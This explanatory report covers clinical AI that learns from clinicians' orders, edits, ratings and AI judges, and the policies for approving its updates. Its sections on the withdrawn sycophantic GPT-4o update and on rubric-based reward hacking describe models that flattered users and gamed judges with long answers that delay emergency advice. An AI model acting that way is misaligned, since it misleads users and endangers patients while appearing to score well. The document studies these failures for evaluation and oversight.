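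These figures measure how well the network predicts what Stanford doctors do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors make mistakes, so their orders are not a gold standard, and that experts largely can't vet so many decisions. They also excluded every order that appeared fewer than 256 times, which cut the list from 14,914 orders to 1,639. The remaining orders account for more than 90% of those placed, but the network can't suggest an unusual drug for a patient with an unusual disease.

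The Stanford group also tested whether such a program should learn from all doctors or only from good ones. According to Stanford's Scope blog, the researchers identified good doctors by comparing the number of their patients who died within 30 days with the number a model predicted. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had unusually low patient mortality and 110 had unusually high patient mortality. The researchers then compared the learned order lists with guidelines for six common reasons for admission and with the care of patients who did better than expected.

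| Source of the orders | AUC against guidelines | Average AUC against care of patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

This result may not count against giving more weight to experts. The program learned from 5,230 patients in the all-clinician group and only 1,046 in the low-mortality group, so it may have done better with the larger group because it had more data. Mortality is also a rough measure of one doctor's skill, since many people treat each inpatient.

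Jonathan Chen, the senior author, told the blog that learning from everyone cancelled out the unusual behaviour of individual doctors. But averaging can't remove a mistake that most doctors share, and a teaching hospital whose doctors mostly follow guidelines is a poor place to test for such mistakes. The evidence is also indirect, because the randomised trial in *OrderRex clinical user testing* (Kumar, Aikens and colleagues, 2020) had 43 physicians work on simulated cases rather than treat patients.

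Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment adviser, illustrates the opposite problem, in which a system gives the same advice everywhere but that advice may reflect one hospital's local practice. IBM developed it with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose treatment preferences shaped its advice, and sold it to hospitals in countries such as India and South Korea, where patients, drugs and insurance rules were different. Researchers often assessed it by counting how often its advice matched the choices of local doctors. A mismatch could mean that the advice didn't account for a local constraint, that the New York oncologists' preference was debatable, or that the local doctors were behind the evidence. The rate of agreement can't distinguish between these explanations.

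### A sepsis model trained at each hospital

Epic Systems, a major supplier of health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that used the same formula at every hospital. The model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can train on its own records. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it.

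Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally trained copies of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
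|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At the same four systems, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The second version is clearly better, but the study can't show how much of the gain came from local training, because every site used a locally trained copy and Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed problems with its methods.

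One of those problems was that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, showed how accurately a model can predict outcomes by following doctors' suspicions. Their data on 42.9 million admissions contained patients' demographics, administrative details and the charges that clinicians' decisions generated, but no vital signs or test results. With charges from the first day alone, their model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published results from full records. *Behind the paper* gives the example of troponin, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect a heart attack. A model can predict heart attacks accurately from the order itself without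 being useful to the doctor who placed it.

It is less clear whether the second version still relies on such signs. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a copy trained at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Its AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, but didn't drop when they used cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff. The drop with the lactate cutoff may partly reflect a change in which patients remained in the analysis. A measure of precision that rises when sepsis is more common increased with the same cutoff, from 0.24 to 0.38.

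A locally trained model can also pick up doctors' habits through the definition of sepsis. Both studies used a definition that requires signs of suspected infection, which Wong and colleagues defined as a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Infections that doctors miss therefore go unrecorded, as in the AI Clinician's data, and each copy of the model partly learns which patients its local doctors suspect of having an infection. Some of the care in the four systems' training records may also have been a response to alerts from the first version, which they used before switching.

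### When experts share a bias

Capability weights can make a local error worse, an effect Singh and colleagues call amplification bias. If highly rated clinicians trained in the same place or absorbed the same culture, the weights strengthen the bias they share. The reward model then converges on the error faster than it would with equal weights.

Suppose 12 of 15 experts at a hospital prefer an outdated operation, but only 10 of the other 35 clinicians do. With equal weights, 22 of 50 responses (44%) favour the operation, and the system ranks it below the alternative. With the largest weights from the table on suppression bias (4.6 for an expert and 1.8 for a less capable clinician), 55% of the weighted responses favour the operation, so the system recommends it.

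The same weights would protect a difficult but correct recommendation from suppression bias, and the hospital can't tell from the responses which situation it is in. Singh and colleagues say that detecting amplification requires comparisons with guidelines, other sites or patient outcomes. A hospital that can't make these comparisons has little reason to trust a large expert weight.

### What payment adds to a preference

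Payment rules can also change which action counts as preferred. Singh and colleagues propose a reward model that takes the payment contract as an input, so the same action can score differently for the same patient under different contracts. In their example, clinicians prefer a cardiology referral under fee-for-service payment and override it under a contract that rewards outcomes. A clinician who sees only the top-ranked action can't tell whether it ranked first because of its medical benefit or because of the contract.

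Singh and colleagues argue that a system trained where payment rewards visits will fit local practice well and still serve patients badly, and they consider outcome-based contracts the remedy. Their concern is reasonable, but outcome-based contracts, which their platform operates under, can also distort care. Suppose the target in the ACCESS payment model is a systolic blood pressure below 130. Lowering one patient's pressure from 134 to 128 meets the target, while lowering another's from 175 to 145 doesn't, although the second patient probably benefits more. A reward model that includes the contract could learn to favour effort on the first patient.

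Contracts also change, and a model trained under an old contract would keep recommending what that contract rewarded. Singh and colleagues describe this problem but leave it for later research. A developer could reduce both problems by scoring clinical benefit separately from payment and showing clinicians where the two differ.

### Unequal treatment that a system can learn

At Hospital B, the updated system would affect clinicians who had never undertreated anyone. A newly hired doctor would see the low dose as the recommendation, and if she accepted it, the system would record her agreement. Deleting ethnicity from the data might not help, because the system could infer it from a patient's address, language or insurance.

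Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk. If an expert overrides a recommendation for a minority patient without a clinical reason, their framework could treat the override as highly reliable and recommend less for similar patients. The framework has no fairness constraint, and they say it needs one before large-scale use. They mention two candidates:

- demographic parity, which requires the system to recommend a treatment equally often in each group;
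- equal opportunity, which requires it to recommend the treatment equally often among the patients in each group who need it.

Demographic parity is a poor fit when groups have different needs. If a third of one group and a fifth of another have severe pain, giving both groups strong pain relief at the same rate would leave some patients in pain or overtreat others.

Equal opportunity suits medicine better, but it depends on an accurate record of need. Suppose 100 patients in the undertreated group have severe pain, but staff record it for only 50. The system recommends strong pain relief for 45 of those 50 and for none of the other 50. In other groups, it recommends strong pain relief for 126 of 140 patients with severe pain. The system passes the test because both rates are 90% when calculated from the records. But in the undertreated group, only 45% of patients with severe pain got the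 recommendation.

Fairness checks on the sepsis model have the same limitation. Dutta and colleagues found AUCs between 0.88 and 0.92 across racial groups, but these figures can't account for cases missing from the records. If doctors order fewer cultures for one group, more of its sepsis goes unrecorded. Asking patients about their pain, or having outside reviewers examine a sample of charts, would provide a check that relies less on the staff whose decisions are in question.

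### Are patients owed the same system everywhere?

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish change in a system over time from differences between copies of it at different sites. They argue that the debate about adaptive systems has concentrated on change over time and underestimated the differences between sites. If two hospitals install identical copies and each copy learns from its own hospital's patients, the copies can eventually give different advice for the same patient.

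These differences can be unfair. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that one copy may stop improving while others progress, leaving patients at that site with an effectively obsolete product. Doctors who work at several hospitals have to judge how much to trust each copy. Regulators would have to monitor every copy, and informing patients of the risks becomes harder when the risks differ by site.

Federated learning could keep the copies identical. Each hospital trains the shared model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central server, which combines them into a new version for everyone. The records never leave the hospital. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that this requires computing equipment and standardised data that many hospitals can't afford, so some will have to choose between a copy that diverges and no adaptive system.

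A uniform system can also be unfair to patients. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the error is (w − 2)² for one group and (w − 5)² for another. If 90% of patients belong to the first group, the best shared weight is 2.3, which gives an error of 0.09 for the majority and 7.29 for the minority. Hatherley and Sparrow call this aggregation bias and conclude that keeping all copies the same can favour dominant groups over marginalised ones.

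Local copies solve this only if the minority is concentrated at certain hospitals. If every hospital has the same 90–10 mix, each local copy will also settle near 2.3. The developer then needs a model that can treat the two groups differently within each hospital, and enough data from the smaller group.

Patients have a stronger claim to equally good care than to identical software. In the sepsis study, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more of its septic patients. A fairer rule would let sites' copies of the software differ as long as each copy meets the same minimum performance for every major patient group. A site whose copy falls short would have to go back to a shared version.

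### Measuring divergence from a standard

A hospital can measure how far its copy has moved from a reference version by running both on the same cases. Suppose the two give different advice for 120 of 1,000 patients. Reviewers from another hospital look for a reason they can check for each difference. They attribute 70 to the drugs the pharmacy stocks and 30 to missing equipment, which leaves 20 unexplained, or 2% of patients. If that share rises to 5% after an update, the hospital should find out why before it accepts the new version.

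The original release is convenient to compare against, but it may reflect the habits of the place that trained it, as Watson for Oncology illustrates. Comparing the system with guidelines helps if the hospital separates recommendations by the strength of their evidence. A departure from advice based on several large trials is a warning sign, while a departure from expert opinion may only need a closer look.

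Language models could do part of this comparison. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, was 94% accurate on recommendations from the American Heart Association. Only three of its 158 errors were on recommendations with the strongest evidence, while 101 were on those based on limited data or expert opinion. An automatic check may therefore be least reliable when the evidence is weak, which is also when clinicians have the most room to disagree.

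The hospital also has to settle on one definition of a condition before it compares versions of the model. In the records that Dutta and colleagues examined, 5,832 encounters counted as sepsis under a definition common in research, 3,881 under one designed for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on a national quality measure. A hospital that changed definitions between versions could mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the model.

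A single figure for divergence can hide a problem like the one at Hospital B. Suppose 15 of the 20 unexplained differences concern 100 patients from one ethnic group, and the other five are spread among the remaining 900. Unexplained divergence is still 2% overall, but 15% in that group and about 0.6% among everyone else.

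## Language models that learn from edits, ratings and AI judges

An edited discharge letter contains far more detail than a click on an alert, but learning from clinicians' responses to a language model is complicated. Two versions of a letter almost always differ in wording, and most of the differences don't matter, so a hospital can't simply count disagreements as it can with two versions of a dosing system.

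One widely used example is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. One company's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor sees a man with high blood pressure who has had chest pain. She tells him to take 2.5 mg of ramipril and to go to the emergency department if the pain returns. The AI scribe's draft note gives the dose as 5 mg and leaves out the emergency instruction. The doctor corrects the dose, adds a potassium result from another screen, turns the paragraphs into bullet points and signs the note without noticing that the instruction is missing.

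| What happened | Was the information in the recording? | What a model could learn from the signed note |
|---|---|---|
| She corrected the dose | Yes | To copy doses accurately |
| She added the potassium result | No | To write results it has never seen |
| She switched to bullet points | Not applicable | One doctor's taste in layout |
| She missed the omitted instruction | Yes | That such notes don't need the instruction |

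### Fine-tuning on edits

In the simplest method, the developer treats the signed note as the correct answer and trains the model to produce it from the recording. This makes every word of the signed note more likely, including the potassium result, which isn't in the recording. The model learns only that notes like this one contain a potassium level, not where to find it, and it may invent a plausible one for the next patient.

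*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 encounters from a deployed AI scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, meaning a clinical change that the model's inputs don't support. The researchers have ties to Abridge, which makes an AI scribe.

The proposed method splits each edited note into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each serve one purpose. Software then checks whether each edit changes clinical content, whether the inputs support it and whether it reflects personal taste. The developer reverses edits that are unsupported or reflect personal taste, then trains the model on the notes with the remaining edits. In the invented case, the training note would keep the corrected dose but lose the potassium result and the bullet points.

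No public dataset of real edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues tested the method on simulated edits. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital admissions, and GPT-5.5 rewrote the drafts to match what the patients' clinicians had written. Training on all the edits made later drafts more like the clinicians' summaries but added unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided adding unsupported content.

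This is reasonable evidence that developers should filter edits. However, nurse practitioners checked only 25 of the simulated edits. The experiment also used research models, so it doesn't show that any scribe in clinical use learns this way. Filtering also can't restore the emergency instruction, because the doctor made no edit there. The potassium result is a bad training target, but it shows which data the scribe lacks. As with the context overrides that Singh and colleagues describe, the better remedy is to give the system that data.

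### What an unedited note proves

If a doctor signs a draft without changing it, that is weak evidence that she saw nothing worth correcting. It doesn't prove that she read the whole note or that the note is accurate and complete.

Drafts often contain errors for the clinician to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that AI reviewers confirmed in a strict check. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have kept them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those inventions, the rate was 24.8%. The consultations were not live care, and no clinician had edited the notes.

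Suppose 313 of 1,000 notes drafted by an AI scribe contain an error. Doctors correct 200 of these and change the wording of 300 accurate drafts. That leaves 500 unedited notes, of which 113, or 23%, contain an error. A developer who treated every unedited note as a correct example would train the scribe to repeat those errors. Automation bias would make the problem worse because doctors would correct fewer errors.

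### Ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers can also ask clinicians to rate drafts with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating takes one click but covers the whole note, so a thumbs-down given because of a wrong dose doesn't show which line was wrong.

The developer can train a reward model on the ratings, as with overrides, or use direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. This method takes pairs of texts and trains the language model to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. A signed note and its draft can form such a pair, but the preference then covers all the doctor's edits at once, including the potassium result.

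ChatGPT is a deployed system that, according to OpenAI, has learned from users' ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check. It also believes that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

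Giving user ratings more weight can favor an agreeable answer over an honest one, as an example with invented scores shows. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while the agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the developer raises that share to 40%, which may seem like a small adjustment, the agreeable answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

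Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

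This is good evidence that an update trained partly on ratings can make a model agree too readily and still pass ordinary tests. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ratings alone, because OpenAI changed other things at the same time, including how the model used memory.

The finding applies only partly to clinicians. A chatbot user often rates advice about his own life, whereas a doctor rates a record of a consultation she conducted, and she is professionally responsible for that record. She would probably mark down a note with a wrong dose even if the rest of it agreed with her. But if she suspects indigestion, she may prefer a note that states it as the diagnosis to one that keeps heart disease as a possibility. She also rates the note before anyone knows whether her diagnosis is right.

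The risk is probably greater for an assistant that suggests diagnoses than for a scribe, because a diagnostic assistant is most useful when it corrects the doctor. OpenAI's account has no separate data on clinicians, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. OpenAI's decision to release the update is more directly relevant to hospitals, since a hospital that approves an update because doctors like it is relying on the same kind of evidence that misled OpenAI.

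### Learning through memory or instructions

A scribe can also adapt through its memory or instructions while its weights stay frozen. After the doctor corrects the dose, the software could store a rule such as "when the doctor states a dose, copy the number from the recording" and retrieve it for later notes.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested stored rules on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank. The agents, language models that can use software tools, attempted each task four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, an agent with memory received feedback and could write a rule for next time. One kind of feedback included only whether the attempt had succeeded, while the other also included the correct actions after a failure.

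| Feedback | Success rate, Mistral Large | Success rate, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Success or failure only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

The improvement came from the stored rules. With corrections, Mistral Large solved nine tasks on the first attempt, when its memory was nearly empty, and 23 on the fourth. It also succeeded on 28.9% of attempts with Claude's rules, a higher rate than with its own.

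The experiment was not clinical. The agents met the same tasks repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much the rules would help with new kinds of task. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

Their feedback was also free of errors, unlike a doctor's edits. The agents had instructions never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified, which makes sense when every correction is right. In a clinic, this could keep a rule based on one doctor's mistake in place, and a memory shared across the hospital would spread that mistake to her colleagues' notes.

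A hospital can read a stored rule and delete it, which is much easier than finding out what fine-tuning did to a model's weights. But someone first has to notice that the rule is causing harm. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of health-care agents and rated methods for detecting and correcting drift as not implemented in about 98% of them.

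### Choosing a version with an AI judge

Clinicians can't check a million notes a week, so developers use AI judges. A team might write 20 versions of the scribe's instructions, run each on the same recordings and keep the version with the highest average score from the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a perspective led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the judge then becomes part of the intervention. An error the judge misses doesn't lower a version's score, so selection can favour versions that make it.

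Omissions are the clearest example. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, with 50% expected by chance. Fox and colleagues suggest that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to check. They cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI judges.

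Rewording the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem, but making the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact notes, so it still missed most omissions.

This blind spot can affect the choice between two versions of a scribe. In a hypothetical example, the judge flags 80% of notes with invented facts and 5% of all other notes, whether or not they omit something important.

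| Per 1,000 notes | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an invented fact | 60 | 20 |
| Notes with an important omission | 100 | 200 |
| Total flawed notes | 160 | 220 |
| Notes the judge flags | 95 | 65 |

The team would choose version B because the judge flags fewer of its notes, although B produces 60 more flawed notes than A.

An AI judge's instructions can affect a score more than the scribe does. In their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues had the same AI model assess 1,295 suspected errors twice, using the same evidence. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The strict standard also excluded real errors. A physician on the research team examined nine suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected despite rating them important, and judged all nine to be genuine. If a team changes the judge's instructions between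 versions of a scribe, it therefore can't tell from the scores whether the scribe improved.

An AI judge can also agree with clinicians most of the time and still be useless. If five of 100 notes are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with clinicians on 95% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports a similar failure in a study of paediatric advice. When asked for a pass or fail verdict, the judges in that study passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

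The perspective also describes a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in correct diagnoses.

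### Training a model to satisfy a judge

A developer can also use the judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model then gets many chances to learn which outputs the judge scores highly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger AI judges then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when the criteria were withheld.

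On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. A longer answer could therefore score higher even if it made more false claims.

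*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way developers add up the points. The usual reward is:

reward = weighted points earned / total positive points available

Suppose there are ten criteria worth one point each. An answer that clearly says to call an ambulance and meets four minor criteria scores 0.5, while one that never mentions an ambulance but meets six minor criteria scores 0.6.

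The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points on average, while naming one more item from the checklist raised it by 7.3. After training, the answers were about four times as long. In one emergency case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

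Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped. The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, cancelling the credit for problems such as delayed urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss. Adding up the points therefore explains part of the loss, and gaps in the criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise, may explain some of the rest.

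AI judges scored the answers in both studies, although physicians had written some of the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once. Both studies used small research models that answered questions, and neither measured harm to patients. Still, training an AI scribe on a summed score would create the same incentive. A note could get full marks with the emergency instruction at the bottom of a long plan, where the next doctor might not see it.

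Other clinical models trained on AI judges' scores have improved on benchmarks, and in two reports clinicians also rated the models without knowing which was which. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* found no prospective study that compared AI judges' labels with clinicians' labels on independent clinical measures.

### When AI-written notes become training data

The doctor's signed note now enters the record without the emergency instruction. If another developer later trains a model on such records, the model may learn to leave the instruction out. That developer may not know that an AI system wrote the first drafts.

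He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this loop in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real clinical text and had it generate new text, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only that generated text, and repeated the process. In an experiment with 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 in the first generated set and 222 in the fourth. In a separate experiment with radiology reports, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample by the fourth generation.

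Counting distinct words could miss the damage. When He and colleagues used a larger model and notes on glaucoma, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the growth came from irrelevant text. Terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common.

These results probably overstate what would happen in a hospital, where clinicians edit drafts and developers can include older records. He and colleagues found that mixing in real data and filtering the generated text preserved much more variety. Adding more generated text didn't prevent the decline.

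Editing can limit how far omissions build up from one model to the next. Suppose each model copies the omissions in its training records and also drops the emergency instruction from 20% of the remaining notes. If nobody corrects the drafts, the instruction is missing from 20% of records after the first model, 36% after the second and 59% after the fourth. If doctors restore half of the missing instructions each time, the share of records without the instruction is 10% after the first model and levels off at about 17%.

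Doctors' additions can also slow the loss of information. The potassium result was a poor target for training the scribe, but adding it gave the record a fact that no model had supplied. To keep that benefit, the hospital would have to store the recording, the draft and the signed note together, and label which words came from the scribe. A later developer could then check the note against the recording and find the instruction that the doctor missed.

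## Testing an update before and after it reaches patients

A single score can favour a worse version, whether the score comes from an AI judge or from a test on patient records. A safer approach is to set several conditions before anyone sees the results. An update should be:

- better than the version it replaces on at least one measure that matters;
- no worse than the original version on any measure by more than a stated margin;
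- not harmful to any important group of patients.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) define an acceptable update in much the same way. It must beat the earlier version on at least one measure and fall no more than a set margin below it on the others. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the margin is two points. An update with 89% sensitivity and 84% specificity is acceptable. An update with 87% sensitivity and 88% specificity would raise fewer false alarms, but it is unacceptable because its sensitivity is three points lower than the original's.

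The condition about groups needs its own test. If a tenth of septic patients belong to one group, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 72% in that group but rise to about 93% in everyone else, and overall sensitivity would still rise to 91%. But estimates for small groups are imprecise. If a group has 100 septic patients and the two versions disagree on ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity is about six points either way. The hospital then can't show that the loss is under two points, and has to collect more cases or accept a wider margin.

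### How small losses add up

If a hospital compares each update only with the previous version and accepts a loss of one percentage point in sensitivity in return for fewer false alarms, ten updates can lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test. The system would then miss 20 of every 100 septic patients instead of 10. If the hospital also compared each update with the original version and allowed a total loss of two points, it would reject the third update.

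Comparing updates only with the original can also miss a drop from one version to the next. If a later version reached 95%, the hospital could replace it with one at 88%, which is still within two points of the original.

Feng and colleagues call this gradual loss bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. The researchers simulated several approval policies with a margin of five points. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated from one update to the next, so two accepted updates in a row lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

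| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsening | Final sensitivity, proposals rising and falling |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Only the last policy did well in both simulations. Feng and colleagues call it BAC, after the "bad approval count" it limits. Under BAC, a proposal has to pass a test against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest.

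BAC also limits how often useless updates pass by chance. If a developer submits 20 useless updates and tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the tests are independent. BAC therefore caps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. In the simulations, the cap was 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each proposal uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the proposal's tests fall outside the window. If the window were endless, the allowance would run out and good updates would rarely pass. Feng and colleagues accept that no policy of this kind can limit errors forever and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

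The guarantee assumes that the patients and data sources stay the same and that the monitoring data represent current patients. It covers software judged on the accuracy of its predictions, not software that prescribes treatment. When Feng and colleagues made performance vary over time but kept the ranking of versions constant, BAC still limited errors. When the ranking kept changing, an update could look better during its test and be worse afterwards, and BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using the policy. That is hard when a hospital wants to update a model because conditions are changing.

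### Learning how readily to approve

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method for changing conditions. It runs several approval strategies in parallel, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives each a weight. After every batch of patients, it updates the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

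A strategy's loss measures the errors of the model it would have deployed, and λ (lambda) sets how fast the weights change. Suppose λ is 1.6, about the average in Feng's simulations, and two strategies start with equal weights. If one has a loss of 0.05 per batch and the other 0.15, after ten batches they have 83% and 17% of the total weight. The system can also withhold its prediction, for a fixed penalty, when no version is good enough.

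Feng proves an upper bound on the average loss, assuming that performance changes only by a limited amount between batches and that the monitoring data are labeled correctly. Contaminated outcomes would violate the labeling assumption. In each of four simulations, the method with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy.

Feng also tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records, using a model that predicted death in hospital and that a simulated developer retrained every quarter. The loss of a locked model rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, while Feng's method gave about 0.08. Caution slightly reduced accuracy here because retraining usually helped. The database shifts patients' dates to protect privacy, which may have smoothed out the sudden changes that make caution worthwhile.

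### A sealed test set

Every approval policy depends on data that can show whether an update is better. A sealed test set consists of patient records that developers can't use to train a model or choose between candidate versions.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the practice of accepting any update that shows a gain on the data used to choose it, then checked the accepted updates on separate records set aside from the start. Across five collections of real and synthetic tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. These false improvements made up 38% to 64% of accepted updates when the apparent gain was half a point or less, but at most 4% when it was more than two points.

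The main cause is selection. Suppose a team tries 20 variants that are exactly as good as the current model, and chance moves each score independently, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear about 1.9 points better than the current model.

Sunaryono's remedy, an acceptance gate, divides the records into three parts. It chooses an update using two parts and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if the lower end of the plausible range for its gain exceeds a minimum. In 12 retrospective clinical tasks, false improvements fell from 20% of accepted updates to none. The reduction was statistically clear across the tasks but not across the six sources they came from, so the clinical evidence is limited. A stricter gate will also reject some real but small improvements.

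A sealed test set becomes less useful as it is reused. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that a developer who tests successive updates on the same records can learn about those records from the results. Telling the developer only whether each update passed reveals less, but repeated passes and failures still give clues, so the paper presents tests that account for this reuse.

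Testing each update on fresh data would avoid the problem. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) does this for AI systems that analyse data, for example in studies of whether two drug products are equivalent. It freezes each proposed version and tests it on newly simulated datasets that contain no real effect. This keeps the chance of ever releasing a version with too many false positives below a set limit, however many updates developers propose. A hospital can't copy the method directly, because it has few new patients with confirmed diagnoses and no simulator that reproduces them reliably.

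New test data raise another difficulty, because the new cases may be easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, who work at the FDA, propose three measures that help to separate a change in the model from a change in the data:

- learning = new model's score on new data − old model's score on new data;
- potential = old model's score on old data − old model's score on new data;
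- retention = the new model's average score on earlier datasets, with more weight on recent ones.

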